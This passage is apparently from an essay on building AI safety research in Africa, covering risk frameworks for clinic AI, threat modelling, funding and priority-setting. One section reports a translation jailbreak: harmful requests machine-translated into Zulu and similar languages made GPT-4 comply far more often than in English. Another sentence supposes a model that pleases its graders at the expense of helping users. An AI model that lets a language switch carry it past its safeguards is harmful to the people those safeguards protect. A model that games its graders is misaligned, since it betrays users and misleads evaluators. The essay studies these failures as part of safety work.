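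The choice of languages is political too. Africa has about 2,000, and the proposal does not name its 25 languages. Segun and colleagues themselves warn that technology companies could create new hierarchies by favouring languages with commercial value. Picking the 25 with the most speakers would reach the most people but repeat that pattern.

### Tracing a danger through a clinic

Ireri and colleagues focus on finding severe dangers before they cause harm. They start from the portability gap, the chance that a test designed for one setting misses dangers in another. This can happen when evaluators study a model's answers without the staff, equipment and power supply around it, or when they assume that a result from London holds in Lilongwe.

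To look for what such tests miss, they split risk into three parts. A hazard is a source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is the extent to which people and systems are in its path. Their example is malaria. From 1955 the World Health Organization led a campaign that used much the same eradication strategy everywhere, and it succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The parasite was a hazard in all these regions, but much of Africa had weaker public health systems and more people exposed.

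Medical AI could follow the same pattern. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. If a model misreads the first cases of an unfamiliar fever, its wrong advice is the hazard. The vulnerability is that there may be no colleague to catch the mistake, since Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people and the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary. Exposure increases if all 1,000 clinics use the same model, because they may make the same mistake in the same week.

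Ireri and colleagues count such a case as severe only if the losses are large enough (5% of a country's GDP for economic damage), come suddenly, and would not have happened without frontier AI. These conditions help a small team focus, but they also exclude the slow disappearance of office jobs and any wave of fraud that AI makes worse but did not create.

### Threat modelling with few resources

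Before testing a model, evaluators need a threat model, which is an account of how a harm could occur. A team with little money can start by collecting similar past events, such as power failures or outbreaks of violence that rumours on social media made worse, and asking what AI would change. It can also hold workshops where local people work through several possible futures. Ireri and colleagues advise doing quick assessments first and studying in depth only the dangers that could cross the threshold for severe harm.

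When local AI specialists are scarce, the team can divide the work. AI experts, wherever they live, estimate what a model could do, and African health officials or conflict analysts estimate what would happen next. For example, AI experts might estimate a 20% chance that a clinic's AI system gives dangerous advice during an outbreak. If Malawian officials estimate a 50% chance that nobody would notice for a week, the combined risk is 10%. Foreign experts who don't know the clinic and imagine a fully staffed hospital might put the second figure at 5%, which would lower the combined risk to 1%.

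Where the state is weak, Ireri and colleagues recommend tracing who is supposed to control the system at each step. For example, a developer may rely on a nurse to approve every recommendation. The team asks what happens when the power fails, the connection drops or the nurse has 80 patients waiting. If the system would carry on unsupervised, it needs a safe default that does not depend on the nurse.

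Places with little internet access need threat models as well. People who are offline can still hear an AI-written rumour on the radio, or lose a benefit because an office elsewhere used AI to decide who qualifies.

### Does Africa have its own kind of misalignment?

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues conclude that African conditions are more likely to reveal universal failures than to produce distinct forms of misalignment, because they differ from the conditions in which developers train and test their models. They looked at three possible sources of distinct forms. The mathematics of training and the basic designs of models are the same everywhere. African data differ, but they record human behaviour, much of which overlaps with behaviour elsewhere.

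This argument rests on how AI models work, and no experiment in the paper tests it, but its account of the mechanism is convincing. A model that learned to please its graders instead of helping users would have the same flaw in Lagos and London, though a conversation in Yoruba might expose it sooner. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to pay for African testing, since a failure found in Lagos could also affect customers in London.

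### How safeguards perform in African languages

The best-known figures come from a 2023 test of an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and gave them to the model, which complied with about 1% of them in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried Zulu and three other languages with little digital text succeeded at least once on 79% of the requests. Anyone with a free translation tool could do this, so a weakness in Zulu put people far from South Africa at risk.

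Members of the international network of safety institutes, including Kenya, ran a broader test in 2025. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili. Overall, safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people still had to check the AI systems' grading of the answers. The two exercises used different models and prompts, so the smaller gap in 2025 does not show how much safeguards improved. Today's leading models are much newer than those tested, so these results may not apply to them.

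Repeating the Brown test would cost little in computing but much more in human checking. Translating 520 requests into 25 languages would produce 13,000 prompts. At 500 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) per answer, the output would cost about $65 per model at $10 per million tokens, the lowest price Ireri and colleagues give for leading models in early 2026. If native speakers spent five minutes checking each translation and its answer, they would need almost 1,100 hours, which would cost roughly $16,000 at $15 an hour.

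Harder tests reverse those proportions. An evaluation with long tasks might use 50 million output tokens. Testing ten models in 25 languages would then cost $125,000 for output alone. Running the largest open models locally avoids the fees but requires equipment worth $40,000 to $300,000. A new African institute could therefore start with simple language tests, which depend more on speakers than on computing power, and use the results to argue for a larger computing budget.

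### Who pays African researchers

Africans have built several AI research networks in the past decade. Since 2017, the Deep Learning Indaba has held a yearly meeting for people who work on machine learning. Its sponsors have included Google and Microsoft. Masakhane, a volunteer network that began in 2019, builds datasets and translation tools for African languages with their speakers. In 2025, Google's charitable arm announced $3 million for this work. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains researchers and studies the safety and governance of advanced AI. Several of its staff also belong to the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town.

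Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) funds such groups. The Canadian and Swedish aid agencies started it in Africa in 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars, and Britain later joined Canada in a larger programme. British and Canadian aid money supported the Cape Town professor Jonathan Shock's work with Ireri and colleagues. One of the 25 people behind the five-point plan works for the Canadian funder, the International Development Research Centre.

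Foreign institutions appear to influence how these researchers frame their questions. Segun and colleagues sort risks into the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. Their discussion of external influence covers American and Chinese companies but not foreign research grants. Ireri and colleagues build on AI companies' definitions of severe harm and recommend the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

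None of this proves that funders steer the conclusions. Shared categories make it easier to be heard abroad, and the British software is free. Both groups also reach conclusions that powerful institutions will dislike, such as the charge that American and Chinese activity in Africa amounts to "something of a digital land grab". It is harder to detect the questions that researchers never asked. A better test would compare what researchers proposed before they saw a funder's call with what they submitted afterwards. Funders could also publish anonymised lists of rejected topics.

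Dependence on foreign funders is a problem even when they don't interfere with research. In 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. An African institute that loses a grant may have to dismiss the only team testing models in Hausa. African governments agreed years ago to spend 1% of GDP on research, but most spend far less. If 54 governments each paid $100,000 a year into a common fund, it would receive $5.4 million a year. That could keep a small institute open between foreign grants, although the fund would need rules to stop governments from vetoing studies of their own surveillance.

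### Setting priorities jointly

Medicine had a similar problem, because researchers and drug companies chose questions that patients would not have put first. The James Lind Alliance, which began in Britain in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to rank unanswered research questions, and people who only do research do not vote. Nearly 1,600 people sent more than 4,000 questions to its partnership on dementia. The organisers merged duplicates and removed questions that existing studies had answered. A second round produced a shortlist, from which a workshop of patients' representatives, carers and professionals agreed on ten priorities.

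A version for AI in Africa could work like this:

1. A steering group with equal numbers of workers' and patients' representatives, public officials and researchers sets the rules. Funders attend without a vote and say in advance how much money will follow the ranking.
2. Interviewers collect questions in several languages, including by phone and at markets, so that people who are offline can take part.
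3. Researchers merge the questions, remove those with good answers and publish the reasons.
4. Participants hear short briefings on unfamiliar dangers, then score the remaining questions.
5. The organisers publish each group's scores next to the final ranking.

How the organisers combine the scores can decide the result. Suppose three groups score three questions from 0 to 100.

| Question | Workers and patients | Officials | Safety researchers | Average, groups count equally | Average, 10, 10 and 40 people attend |
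|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do AI systems give dangerous medical advice in Chichewa? | 80 | 90 | 60 | 77 | 68 |
| What happens to the incomes of clerks whom AI replaces? | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Could an AI model help someone make a pathogen undetected? | 30 | 50 | 95 | 58 | 77 |

Medical advice ranks first and pathogens last if each group counts equally, but pathogens rank first if each person has one vote and two-thirds of the voters are safety researchers. Attendance could have affected the results of the Abu Dhabi meeting in the same way, since participants voted and only three contributors came from African institutions.

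Ranking research priorities does not by itself ensure that they are funded. A comparison of the James Lind Alliance's priorities with clinical trials registered in Britain found that drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, but 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Funders should therefore commit a sum before they know which priorities will rank highest.

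Another weakness is that the Alliance's process usually takes more than a year, during which AI developers may release several new models. Organisers could keep the broad priorities for three years and let a smaller group choose the models and tests every few months. They should also leave part of the budget outside the process, because the public cannot ask for research on a danger that only specialists have noticed.

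### Catastrophic risks or present harms?

Africa has so few AI safety researchers that work on engineered pathogens takes time away from work on fraud. In Ghana, according to Segun and colleagues, criminals already use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and trick people into sending mobile money. Laboratories in San Francisco and London employ many people to study pathogens and loss of control, so one more researcher in Accra adds little. Hardly anyone abroad will check whether a chatbot helps a fraudster who writes in Twi. African governments can also act on fraud, but they cannot stop a training run in California. Critics of foreign funding add that well-paid posts on catastrophic risk could draw the best graduates away from local problems.

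Researchers on the other side reply that a catastrophe would also harm Africa. The continent already has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, and an engineered epidemic would hit clinics that have too few staff for ordinary outbreaks. If no Africans work on these dangers, foreigners will keep writing the threat models and may make wrong assumptions about African hospitals. A government that has to decide within days whether to restrict an AI model would also need advisers it trusts, and it could not train them in that time. Governments that mostly talk about development are unlikely to train them beforehand.

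In the final study in the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues, Chad Jones calculates that it is probably worth spending more than 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. His central estimate is about 16%. For Malawi, 1% would be around $110 million. But Jones estimates total spending, not who should do the work. Even if he is right, a Malawian researcher might achieve more by testing AI medical advice in Chichewa while richer countries pay for nearly all the work on reducing that risk.

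The disagreement therefore depends largely on what would happen if the African researcher did something else. Ireri and colleagues help here, although they aim to promote work on severe risks. If the mechanisms of misalignment are universal, a laboratory anywhere can study them, but the vulnerabilities that turn a failure into a disaster are local, and outsiders know little about them. On that reasoning, a pooled African fund should favour work that needs local knowledge, whether the harm is the theft of a month's wages or an epidemic. For example, a test of whether safeguards hold in Zulu covers requests for help in causing either harm.

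The two camps are also less separate than the argument suggests. Cecil Abungu, Stephanie Kasaon and Jonathan Shock contributed to both African programmes, one covering scams and job losses and the other mass casualties. Some choices between topics remain, because research on job losses does not help explain pathogens. Priorities for pooled funding need not bind individual researchers, and a mathematician in Kampala has as much right to work on alignment theory as one in Toronto.

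A sensible fund would still pay for a few specialists in catastrophic risk, mainly so that African governments have experts to consult. It should pay for more if foreign institutes stop sharing their methods and results, because the governments would then have no other source of advice.
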